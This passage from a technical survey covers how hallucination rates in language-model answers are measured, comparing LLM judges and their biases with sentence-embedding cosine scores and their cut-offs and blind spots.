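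Judges probably reject fewer sentences that match the reference when the reference is the original one than when it has been swapped. GPT-5's own answer differed from the original reference on 351 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions, yet it accepted more than 99% of the sentences that matched the original references. GPT-4o's answer differed on 327 questions, and it accepted about 95% of such sentences. Most disagreements with the original references therefore didn't lead to a rejection, perhaps because many questions had more than one defensible answer.

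After plausible swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-4o rejected about 29% of the sentences that matched the reference. If 5% of a benchmark's references conflicted as strongly with GPT-4o's knowledge, a rough calculation suggests these rejections would add at most 1.4 percentage points to the hallucination rate. This error is small for a single model's score but could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

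Changing the prompt helped only partly. With GPT-4o on SciQ, the accuracy gap after random swaps was 48.7 points. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced it to 34.1, while worked examples of swapped references left it almost unchanged at 49.2. Asking for reasoning before the verdict increased it to 66.2 but reduced the gap after plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap. In all 50, the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and then marked the answer that matched it incorrect too.

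Training a judge to follow references may work better, and Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on examples of conflict. But in an early attempt to train judges with references, *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) found that judges fine-tuned without references did poorly when given them, and those fine-tuned with references did poorly without them. Training on both kinds of example reduced the problem. Most evaluators, though, will find it easier to choose a judge that already follows references well.

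In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had GPT-4o and human annotators grade 50 free-text answers, some of them based on passages that contradicted the answering model's own knowledge. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the ground-truth answer. But if the labels were evenly split, the difference between the kappas comes to about three answers in 50, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

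Sun and colleagues also warn that stronger models may make this problem worse. They asked six models to answer questions using only a supplied passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop in accuracy, about 31 points, when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way. However, GPT-5.2 was answering questions, not grading answers, and when Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 directly as a judge, they found very little of the problem. An evaluator who plans to use a newer judge can check for the problem by swapping the references of 50 or 100 questions and seeing whether the verdicts change to match.

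### When the reference is wrong

A judge that always follows the reference will repeat the reference's mistakes. One question in Lee and colleagues' experiment asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference is "separationism", but GPT-4o answered "secularism". Many people would accept that answer, but a strict judge would call it a hallucination.

Such errors are common in unchecked questions. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn 592 questions with several answers into questions with one answer each. Human annotators then searched the web to check that each question was clear and its answer correct. They edited 67 questions and rejected 28, or 16% in total. Without this check, some correct answers would have been marked wrong because the question allowed more than one answer or its recorded answer was incorrect.

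A judge can also use its own knowledge to catch false details that the reference doesn't cover. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the ground-truth answer is "Yes". The model repeated a deliberately false passage that recommended sanding the tooth and applying motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues count this as a judge error because the answer agreed with the ground truth, but the judge was right to flag it under the definition "plausible but incorrect".

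It would therefore be a mistake to make a judge disregard all its background knowledge. But if it overrides the reference without saying so, the evaluator can't tell which verdicts are based on the reference and which on the judge's training data. One solution is to ask the judge for a label based on the reference and a separate note if the reference looks wrong. A person can then check the questions with notes and apply any correction to the grading of every model, which keeps the grading consistent.

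### Answers from the same model family

A judge may favour answers from its own model or a closely related one, possibly because the style is familiar. Another possible reason, which matters more for detecting hallucinations, is that related models may have learned the same falsehood, so the judge does not flag it.

Lee and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that found this kind of preference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) also lists it among the biases that can distort comparisons between models. But much research on judges asks which of two responses is better or how good a response is overall, and style can affect those judgments more than it can affect a check against a short reference.

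Evidence of self-preference is mixed when judges grade against references. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, InstructGPT graded its own answers too generously in one setting and too strictly in the other. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) compared judges with human majority votes on TruthfulQA. On answers from Llama-3.1-70B, kappa was 0.74 when the model judged itself and 0.78 when the judge was Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from another family. Self-preference could explain this difference, but the difference is small, and kappa doesn't show whether the Llama judge's errors favoured its own answers.

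Lee and colleagues' experiment also gives indirect evidence on whether judge models favor their own writing. GPT-4o wrote all the sentences that the judges graded, yet it rejected 86% of its own sentences that matched random swapped references on SciQ. Any bias toward its own writing was too weak to offset its tendency to reject factually wrong answers.

Using a judge from another model family is an easy precaution, particularly when the evaluation compares models from several companies and only one of them supplied the judge. It is unlikely to fix the other errors described here; Llama, Qwen and GPT judges all overrode reference answers, for example.

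### Order, length and tone

Some well-known biases apply only when a judge compares two answers. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of answers without a reference, then reversed the order within each pair. Its verdict stayed the same for only 68.9% of the pairs. This figure doesn't measure the reliability of a judge that grades one answer at a time, because there is no order to influence the grade.

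Answer length can affect a judge's verdict both when it compares two responses and when it grades one against a reference. Lee and colleagues list earlier findings that judges favour longer and better-formatted responses. One of the studies they cite is about AlpacaEval, in which a judge chooses the better of two responses. A longer response may win there because it looks more thorough. In reference-based grading, a longer answer contains more claims, so the judge has more chances to miss a false one or object to a true one. In 2023, text-davinci-003 was too lenient with InstructGPT's long answers and too strict with Bing Chat's, so a single correction for length would not have fixed both.

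According to the earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite, judges favour answers without epistemic markers, which are phrases that express how sure the speaker is. "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain" names the same city as "Canberra", so both answers should get the same factual grade. If judges show this bias when grading against a reference, a cautious model will appear to hallucinate more than a confident one with the same knowledge.

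An evaluator can test whether hedging affects a judge's labels by adding hedges to samples of correct and false answers, then having the judge grade the original and hedged versions. The facts stay the same, so any label that changes is an error, or at least shows that the prompt needs a rule about hedged answers. The same method works for length if the added text is true and relevant.

### Right names and false details

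Judges are often too lenient. The best test of this on a factual dataset is *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), in which thirteen judges graded nine models' answers to TriviaQA questions. The judges saw reference answers and replied only "correct" or "incorrect". Only the largest and best judges agreed reasonably well with people, and even these gave scores up to 5 points away from the human scores. The error analysis showed a bias toward leniency.

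One likely cause is that the judge finds the reference in the answer and gives too little weight to the rest. For example, "The capital is Canberra or Sydney" contains the right name but doesn't answer the question. In their prompt, Goloburda and colleagues instruct the judge to mark such an answer incorrect if any of the candidates it offers is wrong. For questions with several acceptable answers, every item in the response must be on the list of correct answers. These rules are easy to apply and don't penalize a model for leaving items out.

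Judge models have more trouble catching false details that follow a correct answer. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to label answers to TruthfulQA and NQ-Open questions, and checked its labels for 100 prompts by hand. They counted an entire response as hallucinated if any part of it was unsupported or fabricated. GPT-4's accuracy was 87% to 92%, depending on which of four models had written the answers. They note that the judge may pass a response that starts correctly and later adds a made-up detail, though some of the disagreement may reflect their stricter criterion.

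Some judges also accept wrong answers that don't contain the right name, provided they are plausible. When Lee and colleagues gave judges the original, correct references on SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 53.5% of the plausible wrong answers, compared with 15.5% of the random ones. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 30.6% of the plausible ones, Llama-3.3-70B 16%, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 about 1% each.

Missing plausible wrong answers may be the most serious error a judge can make in a study of hallucinations, because those are the answers it is supposed to find. A small model is cheap to run as a judge, but the evaluator should first test it on false answers that are close to the truth. Llama-3.1-8B would have looked much better than it was in a test with obviously wrong answers.

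### Prompts, runs and versions

The same judge can behave quite differently with another prompt. When Lee and colleagues replaced the SimpleQA prompt with the one Kamalloo and colleagues used in 2023, GPT-4o's accuracy gap on SciQ rose from 48.7 to 74.3 points for random swaps and from 22.0 to 44.0 points for plausible swaps. Thakur and colleagues also found that judges were sensitive to the complexity of the prompt. An evaluator comparing two sets of models therefore needs to keep the prompt fixed, and can get some idea of its influence by grading a sample with a second reasonable prompt.

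Repeated runs show how much the result depends on randomness in the judge's output. An evaluator who publishes a rate should repeat the grading at the temperature used to produce that rate, not at the high temperature that Haas and colleagues chose for finding ambiguous cases, and report the share of labels that changed.

Changing the judge version can have large effects that an ordinary accuracy check misses. On SciQ with original references and random wrong answers, GPT-4o scored 98.5% and GPT-5 scored 97.6%, but with swapped references, GPT-5 was ahead by 45 points. When an old judge is retired, the evaluator should compare it with its replacement on both typical and difficult cases. The difficult cases could include references that conflict with common knowledge, hedged answers, answers with several candidates, and long answers with one false detail.

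### Why reported agreement ranges so widely

Papers that use a judge model usually include a short check against people, with results ranging from near-perfect agreement to clear disagreement. At the high end, Goloburda and colleagues report 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% agreement for GPT-5 on their three types of question, and *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% for GPT-4 as a judge of answers about images.

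| Study | Judge | Answers that people checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goloburda and colleagues | GPT-5 | 50 short answers per model for each question type | 98.0% to 100% |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | GPT-4 | 200 answers about images | 97% |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | GPT-4 | four models' answers to 100 prompts | 87% to 92% |
| Valjakka and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 300 answers from one model | 88%, kappa 0.76 |
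| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 answers | kappa 0.79 |

The grading tasks differed in difficulty. Goloburda and colleagues told the models to answer in one short sentence, and people had already removed unclear questions. The 100% figure is for ambiguous questions, where the judge only had to decide whether the model had asked for clarification or committed to an answer. About two thirds of the questions in Kogilathota and colleagues' dataset had yes or no answers. Valjakka and colleagues' judge had to look for any false specific claim in answers of up to about a hundred tokens.

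A judge's reliability can depend heavily on the dataset. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Llama-3.1-70B reached a kappa of 0.93 on GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA, which has mostly straightforward trivia, but 0.74 on its own answers to TruthfulQA. Specialist subjects can be harder still. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models attempted a Polish legal qualification exam, and automatic grades differed substantially from those of human examiners. Developers can test a judge for such subjects on the human labels released with *No Free Labels*, a study of judges without human grounding. One of its questions, for example, is about three methods of accounting for ownership in other companies.

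Small samples add uncertainty. If a judge matches a person on all 50 answers, a 95% confidence interval for its true agreement extends down to about 93%. With 100 answers and an observed agreement of 90%, the interval extends about six points on each side. Some of the differences in the table could therefore be due to chance, though probably not the difference between 88% and 98%.

Raw agreement also looks better when hallucinations are rare. In Kogilathota and colleagues' full dataset, GPT-4 flagged about 11% of answers on average. If their validation sample had the same proportion, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people about 89% of the time. Agreement of 97% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.84, which is still good but leaves more room for improvement than the raw figure.

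Kappa can also mislead when nearly all responses get the same label. In *AdversaBench* (2026), three judges graded 45 responses to adversarial prompts and marked nearly all of them as failures. Two of the judges agreed on 87% of the responses, but chance agreement was also about 87%, so kappa was slightly below zero. There were too few passes to tell whether the judges would agree on difficult cases. The four counts of true and false positives and negatives are more useful than percent agreement or kappa, because readers can see how many examples of each kind the sample contained.

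The counts also show the direction of the errors, which matters as much as their number. Suppose people find 300 hallucinations among 1,000 answers. One judge misses 100 of them but makes no other mistakes, so it reports a rate of 20%. Another finds all 300 but also flags 100 sound answers, so it reports 40%. Both agree with the human labels 90% of the time. Thakur and colleagues found that judges with high agreement can still assign very different scores, and this is one way that can happen.

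Agreement between a human and a judge also depends on whether they follow the same criterion. Goloburda and colleagues' annotator used the same guidelines as the judge, so the check measured how well GPT-5 applied them, not whether they defined a correct answer well. Kogilathota and colleagues used lenient criteria to avoid false positives, while Jalilifard and colleagues were strict about minor details. The same judge can therefore do well in one study and poorly in another, even if it reads answers equally well in both.

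### Voting and human review

Using several judges can reduce errors if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8% of answers. But if all three are wrong on the same 6% of answers, and only their other errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 6.5%. Adding more judges that share those errors can't bring the rate below 6%.

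*Reference-Guided Verdict* found that, in most cases, a majority vote of judge models agreed with the human majority more closely than individual judge models did. This directly supports using panels for reference-based grading, although the judges were 2024 models or older. *Judging the Judges* found near-perfect agreement among three people who graded 1,200 answers to trivia questions, so one careful person may be a better check than several models for easy factual questions.

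Panels of judges can't be relied on to correct knowledge conflicts. After random swaps on SciQ, eleven of Lee and colleagues' thirteen judges, from all three model families, lost at least 40 points, so most panels drawn from them would have repeated the error. With GPT-4o, voting among several replies from the same judge barely changed the gap after random swaps (65.4 points, compared with 66.2 for a single chain of reasoning), but it reduced the gap after plausible swaps from 17.8 to 11.8. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that such methods don't explicitly model the judge's error rates, which statistical correction requires.

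Disagreement within a panel of judges helps evaluators choose which answers a person should read. So does an "unsure" label, provided the evaluator doesn't count unsure answers as sound or hallucinated before someone has checked them. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), which used a judge to label job postings, recommends sending people the cases that the model flags as borderline or inconsistent. This will help with vague answers and incomplete references. It is less likely to catch a judge's confident errors, so people should also check a sample of the answers on which all the judges agreed.

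Clearer rules also have limits. In the same study, the prompt instructed the judge to count a single mention of mentoring as evidence of communication skills only if the job posting elaborated on it or gave other cues. Even with a carefully refined prompt, the judge sometimes failed to apply such detailed rules consistently. Job postings differ from factual answers, but judges probably have the same problem with rules about approximate numbers or minor details. After adding a rule, an evaluator should check that the judge follows it on new examples, because results on the examples used to write the rule are likely to be too favourable.

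Better reference answers help every judge, and they need checking only once for all the models in a test. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its scores and judgments for most of their examples when it had a reference, so errors in the references can affect many verdicts. Even with checked references, people still need to label some answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels required by more than half.

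## How sentence embeddings score closeness to true answers

A sentence encoder needs no prompt and gives no reply to parse, so it avoids several problems of judge models. But the evaluator has to choose an encoder and a similarity cut-off, and both choices can change the measured hallucination rate considerably.

### From text to one vector

The encoder splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then adjust each token's vector based on the other tokens, so in "It is Sydney, not Canberra", the final vector for "Canberra" can reflect the "not" before it.

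This leaves one vector per token, and a step called pooling combines them. The usual method is to average them. With *n* tokens and final vectors *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the embedding is

*v* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) / *n*

Some encoders are instead trained to represent the whole text in the vector of the first or last token, which they use as the embedding. Either way, the embedding has the same number of dimensions however long the text is, so a program can compare a one-word reference with a paragraph. But a long answer has to be represented in as few dimensions as a short one, and a single wrong date may barely change its vector.

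The approach goes back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, an earlier language model from Google, could compare two sentences, but it had to read them together. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once and compares the stored vectors, which cut the time to about five seconds.

### Training that pulls related texts together

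Averaging the token vectors of an ordinary language model gives poor sentence embeddings, because the model wasn't trained to make those averages comparable. Reimers and Gurevych trained their encoder on pairs of sentences that people had labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither. They also tried training on triplets, in which the encoder had to place a sentence closer to a related sentence than to an unrelated one.

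Most later encoders use contrastive training, which extends the idea behind the triplets. The developers collect many pairs of related texts, such as paraphrases, or questions with their answers. For each text *a* in a batch, the encoder should give its partner *p* a higher cosine than the other candidate texts *t*ⱼ in the batch. A common loss function, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(*a*, *p*) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*a*, *t*ⱼ) / τ) ]

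The sum includes the partner, and the constant τ controls how much small differences in cosine affect the loss. The loss falls when the partner's cosine rises or the other cosines fall, so training moves the embeddings of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

The training pairs mark texts as related without indicating whether they are true, so an encoder may place a false answer near a true one on the same subject. Tests with negated and swapped facts confirm this. The training loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding 0.2 to every cosine would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore gives no fixed meaning to a cosine of 0.8, and one encoder may give most pairs higher values than another does.

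### The score and an example

The cosine similarity of an answer vector *a* and a reference vector *r* is

cos(*a*, *r*) = (*a* · *r*) / (|*a*| |*r*|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Dividing by the two lengths leaves only the direction. The result can range from −1 to 1. If a question has several references, the embedding score is the highest of the cosines:

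score(*a*) = maxᵢ cos(*a*, *r*ᵢ)

Because of the maximum, an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it, for false answers as well as true ones.

When the dataset lists known wrong answers *w*ⱼ, as TruthfulQA does, the evaluator can subtract closeness to those:

difference(*a*) = maxᵢ cos(*a*, *r*ᵢ) − maxⱼ cos(*a*, *w*ⱼ)

A positive difference means that the answer is closer to a true answer than to any listed false one.

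A small example shows how both scores can behave. It uses made-up three-dimensional vectors, whereas a real encoder would use hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Suppose the reference "Canberra" has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "Sydney" is the only known wrong answer. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is their dot product.

| Answer | Invented vector | Cosine with "Canberra" | Cosine with "Sydney" | Difference |
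|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| "Canberra, where the federal parliament has sat since 1927" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| "Perth" | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The cosine between "Sydney" and the reference is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The cosine for the true elaboration is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, because the extra material about parliament points in a direction that the reference lacks. The false answer scores twice as high as the true one, so no cut-off would label both correctly. A cut-off of 0.5 or 0.9, for example, would pass "Sydney" and flag the elaboration.

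Subtracting closeness to "Sydney" fixes this pair, because the difference is negative for the false answer and positive for the true one. But "Perth", which isn't on the list, gets the highest difference of the three.

Adding a longer reference also helps only partly. If the new reference has the invented vector (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), the elaboration's score rises to 0.86, but "Sydney" still scores 0.96 against the original reference.

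### Choosing a cut-off

To get a hallucination rate from the scores, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off and flag every answer below it as a hallucination. In the invented example from the explanation of AUROC, three sound answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two hallucinations score 0.7 and 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 catches one of the two hallucinations and gives a rate of 20%. A cut-off of 0.75 catches both but also flags a sound answer, which gives 60%. The true rate is 40%, so both estimates are off by 20 percentage points, even though each cut-off labels four of the five answers correctly.

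The best way to choose a cut-off is to have people label a sample of answers, try many cut-offs on it, and test the best one on other answers. *IRIT-Berger-Levrault at SemEval-2024* (Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this for a competition on detecting hallucinations in machine translations, paraphrases and definitions of words, rather than in answers to questions. In one example, the reference translation was "I polished up the floor and furniture" and the model wrote "I've got the floor and the furniture", which all three annotators called a hallucination.

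The team embedded each output and its reference with six encoders and measured the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. They tried cut-offs from 0.60 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 on 1,080 labeled items, then applied the selected values to two test sets of 1,500 items. In the "model-aware" set, competitors could also use the model that wrote the output, but this team's method needed only the output and the reference.

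| Encoder | Cut-off, model-aware | Accuracy | Cut-off, model-agnostic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Base | 0.77 | 75.0% | 0.79 | 75.4% |
| BGE-Large | 0.77 | 76.6% | 0.78 | 76.6% |
| E5-Base | 0.87 | 74.2% | 0.90 | 74.8% |
| E5-Large | 0.87 | 75.4% | 0.89 | 75.1% |
| SF E5 | 0.75 | 75.8% | 0.79 | 76.2% |
| Sentence-T5 XL | 0.86 | 78.1% | 0.85 | 78.2% |

A score of 0.85 passes with BGE-Large and fails with E5-Large, although the two encoders are about equally accurate at their own cut-offs. An evaluator who changes the encoder therefore has to choose the cut-off again. The selected cut-offs were similar for the two test sets, and Bendahman and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the search on the test labels. These findings are encouraging for new data of the same kind, but they don't show that the cut-offs would suit free-text answers with one-word references.

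These results are dated, particularly the comparison with language models. The encoders did better than Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which reached only 51.9% to 67.6% with yes-or-no prompts, but both models were small even in 2024. The best entries in the competition reached 81.2% and 84.7%.

As with judges, accuracy can mislead when hallucinations are rare. Another measure for choosing the cut-off is the geometric mean of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound answers passed, which is low if either share is low. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) used this mean to set cut-offs for HIDE, a detector that examines a model's internal states.

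### Fixed cut-offs in published work

Many studies don't tune the cut-off. In the same 2024 competition, for example, Fallah, Gooran and colleagues (2024), in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06*, used LaBSE, an encoder developed to match sentences across languages. They treated one minus the cosine as the probability of a hallucination and flagged an output if this reached 0.5. This method was 70.6% accurate on the model-aware task and 65.8% on the model-agnostic one. An entailment model using the same two texts reached 77.7% and 78.0%.

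Bendahman and colleagues also reached 78% with cosine similarity, using another encoder and a tuned cut-off, so entailment models are not clearly better than embeddings for this task. Fallah and colleagues used a cut-off far below any of the tuned ones, which may have let many hallucinations through. Neither team tried LaBSE with a tuned cut-off, so the encoder, the cut-off or both could explain the difference in their results. The comparison is also rough because Fallah and colleagues describe their results as coming from trial data.

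For question answering in *INSIDE* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as true only if its cosine similarity with the reference was above 0.9. Their encoder was nli-roberta-large, which was trained on entailment data. Under a second rule, they accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5. Chatterjee and colleagues reused both rules in 2025. Since cosines aren't comparable across encoders, the 0.9 threshold isn't necessarily stricter than the 0.85 in *BEACON*.

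Chen and colleagues and Chatterjee and colleagues used the cosine to supply labels for testing new detectors, as in *BEACON*, rather than to report a hallucination rate. An unsuitable cut-off can therefore make the worse detector look better. Chatterjee and colleagues report their results under both rules, which gives some idea of the effect. They compared HIDE with lexical similarity, which measures how much the wording overlaps when a model answers the same question several times. For answers from Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC across four datasets was as follows:

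| Detector | Labels from cosine above 0.9 | Labels from ROUGE-L above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HIDE | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.686 | 0.707 |

HIDE is ahead with the first set of labels and behind with the second. ROUGE-L labels may favor lexical similarity because that method commonly uses ROUGE-L to compare the answers. The choice of labels affects some detectors more than others. HIDE's average changed by less than half a percentage point for each of the six models, but a detector based on the model's uncertainty about its tokens went from 0.441 to 0.530 on Gemma-2-9B's answers to Natural Questions, from worse than chance to slightly better.

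### An encoder and a judge on the same answers

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) offers a more direct test because people labeled the answers. It presents HalluHunter, a program that writes factual questions from the Wikidata database and looks for wrong answers. Some questions call for a word or phrase, and the answer may not match the recorded one exactly, as with "Great Britain" and "United Kingdom". The researchers therefore compared five ways to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Three annotators checked 500 answers and found 238 that didn't match the recorded answer.

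The paper reports precision (the share of flagged answers that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers the method flagged). The counts and rates below follow from those figures.

| Method | Wrong answers flagged, of 238 | Correct answers flagged, of 262 | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | 233 | 65 | 59.6% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo as judge | 156 | 0 | 31.2% |
| Edit distance (Levenshtein) | 236 | 89 | 65.0% |
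| Word embeddings | 217 | 81 | 59.6% |
| Shared single words | 238 | 148 | 77.2% |

The true error rate was 47.6%. The encoder overestimated it by 12 percentage points and the judge underestimated it by 16, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.0% for the encoder and 83.6% for the judge.

The researchers chose the encoder because it had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall (87.0, against 79.2 for the judge). This was sensible because they wanted to collect as many factual errors as possible for people to analyze, and the encoder missed only five. Anyone estimating a hallucination rate would have to correct either method's result and separate out abstentions, which HalluHunter counts as errors.

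The judge in this test is long out of date, so the comparison doesn't show how an encoder would do against a current judge. The short answers also limit what the test can show. Edit distance, which only counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, scored an F1 of 83.8, about three points below the encoder. An encoder might have a larger advantage on full sentences, where correct answers vary more in wording, but it would also have to fit more true and false detail into one vector. The encoder's cut-off was 0.6, and if the researchers chose it using the same 500 answers, the results probably make the encoder look slightly better than it is.

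### Distances between groups of answers

Another test of embeddings is whether hallucinated answers, as a group, lie farther from the true answers than correct ones do. Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko (2025), in *A novel hallucination classification framework*, tried this with 500 questions from Natural Questions. They prompted Llama 3.1 to write correct and fabricated answers, then encoded these and the reference answers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, widely used encoder. They reduced the vectors to three dimensions with UMAP and measured the distances between the three groups' centroids, or average positions.

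Across four sets of runs, the centroid of the correct answers was 2.39 to 2.93 units from the centroid of the references. The centroid of the fabricated answers was about twice as far, at 5.67 to 5.93 units. Zavhorodnii and colleagues conclude that distances like these could be used to classify a new answer with high probability.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. It shows at most that an encoder can distinguish two kinds of writing from Llama 3.1. The paper reports no accuracy for individual answers, and two groups can have distant centroids even if many of their members overlap. UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbors, so the distances between groups after the reduction are hard to interpret. The centroids also average over questions on many subjects. If the fabricated answers still form a separate group, the likely reason is a shared style or vocabulary, perhaps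 caused by the instruction to fabricate. Hallucinations produced when a model is asked for a correct answer may have no such style. The paper is also an unfinished draft, with editing notes left in the text.

### Small errors in long answers

More recent encoders, some built on language models with about seven billion parameters, can represent longer passages. *CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) tested them on answers of a paragraph or more. The method has a model answer the same question several times, encodes each whole answer as one vector, and treats close agreement between the vectors as a sign of reliability. It can also compare the answers with a reference answer.

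In one test, GPT-4o summarized legal articles, either without errors or with one to ten deliberate factual mistakes. Low scores became somewhat more common as mistakes increased, but the difference was clear only with more than five. With scientific descriptions, a single mistake was enough to separate the false texts from the accurate ones. An encoder's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of text as well as its length. An evaluator who needs to catch a wrong date in an otherwise correct answer should test the encoder on such answers.

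By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drops any text after the first 256 tokens, so a false claim after that point can't affect the score. Short factual answers won't reach this limit, but long explanations may.

### Cost, repeatability and graded scores

An evaluator with 1,000 questions and three references for each needs to encode the 3,000 references only once. Testing each new model then requires encoding its 1,000 answers and computing 3,000 cosines, which takes very little time. A judge model has to read the question, references and answer again for every verdict. In the 2024 competition, LaBSE, which has about 500 million parameters, reached 70.0% accuracy. That was roughly the same as the 69.4% from Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Fallah and colleagues asked to rate the similarity of the same texts.

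Comparing whole-text embeddings also takes less computation than comparing smaller units. For two answers of 100 tokens each, BERTScore compares 10,000 pairs of tokens, while a sentence-embedding score needs one comparison. Besta and colleagues found that their method, with smaller encoders, was 30 to 300 times faster than BERTScore and similar baselines.

The same encoder with the same settings gives the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. As with judges, a downloadable model is safer than one available only as an online service. To make a score reproducible, the evaluator should report the encoder's exact version, the pooling method, the input limit and the cut-off.

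A numerical score gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict, so an evaluator can sort the answers and have people read the lowest-scoring ones first, or those close to the cut-off. Besta and colleagues tested numerical scores on 238 generated biographies in which people had marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. The rank correlation between the scores and the human ratings was 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the encoder (1 would mean the same order). An encoder with 400 million parameters did nearly as well as the best one, which had seven billion. These scores measured agreement among several answers, so the result may not hold for embedding scores that measure closeness to a reference answer.

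A graded score often falls between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being true. Fallah and colleagues used one minus the cosine as a probability of hallucination, and its correlation with the share of annotators who flagged each text was only 0.43 for the model-aware task and 0.46 for the model-agnostic one. To estimate the chance that an answer is true, the evaluator needs human labels for answers with similar scores from the same encoder.

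## Why false answers can score as close as true ones

In the invented example, the false answer "Sydney" scored twice as high against "Canberra" as a true sentence about Canberra did. Real encoders produce similar results. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used MPNet, a strong general-purpose encoder, to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real." The sentence "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine of 0.81. "There is no doubt that global warming is real" had only 0.78, although it makes the original claim more firmly.

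### Shared surroundings and shared wording

An encoder learns to represent words largely from the words around them. This relies on the distributional hypothesis, that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The hypothesis holds well for synonyms, but opposites also occur in similar surroundings, as "hot" and "cold" do in sentences about the weather. Truong and colleagues give this as the reason encoders are insensitive to opposites and negation, so that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. Contrastive training doesn't remove the problem, because it doesn't depend on whether sentences are true.

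The way people write makes this worse, because they can usually contradict a sentence by changing a word or two, while restating it in fresh words changes nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the difference with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct tokens that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. For short instructions and hypotheses, the index was about 0.72 between a sentence and its natural reversal, and about 0.06 between a sentence and a full rewording. With nine encoder configurations and 20 original sentences, the reversal moved the vector less than the rewording in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

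Frias first interpreted this as a finding about encoders, but withdrew that interpretation because the comparison changes both the meaning and the amount of shared wording. When the reversal and the restatement had equal word overlap with the original, the reversal moved the vector more than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. So reversing the meaning does affect the vector, but in ordinary writing, differences in wording can easily have a larger effect.

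### Numbers and names

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers give an investor called Alice a stake of 20% or 5%. An encoder passed if it put the correct answer closer to the question. The encoders passed 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Those built on large language models averaged 56% and the others 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, on numbers such as 0.8, and the average on four-digit integers was 50.0%.

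This is discouraging for answers that contain dates, because years have four digits, although Deng and colleagues left date comparisons out of their data. Their test is also harder in one way than comparing an answer with a reference, because the encoder has to place 20 above 15 rather than just distinguish a wrong year from the right one. The results show that cosines carry little information about the size of a number, but not how far a wrong year would lower an embedding score.

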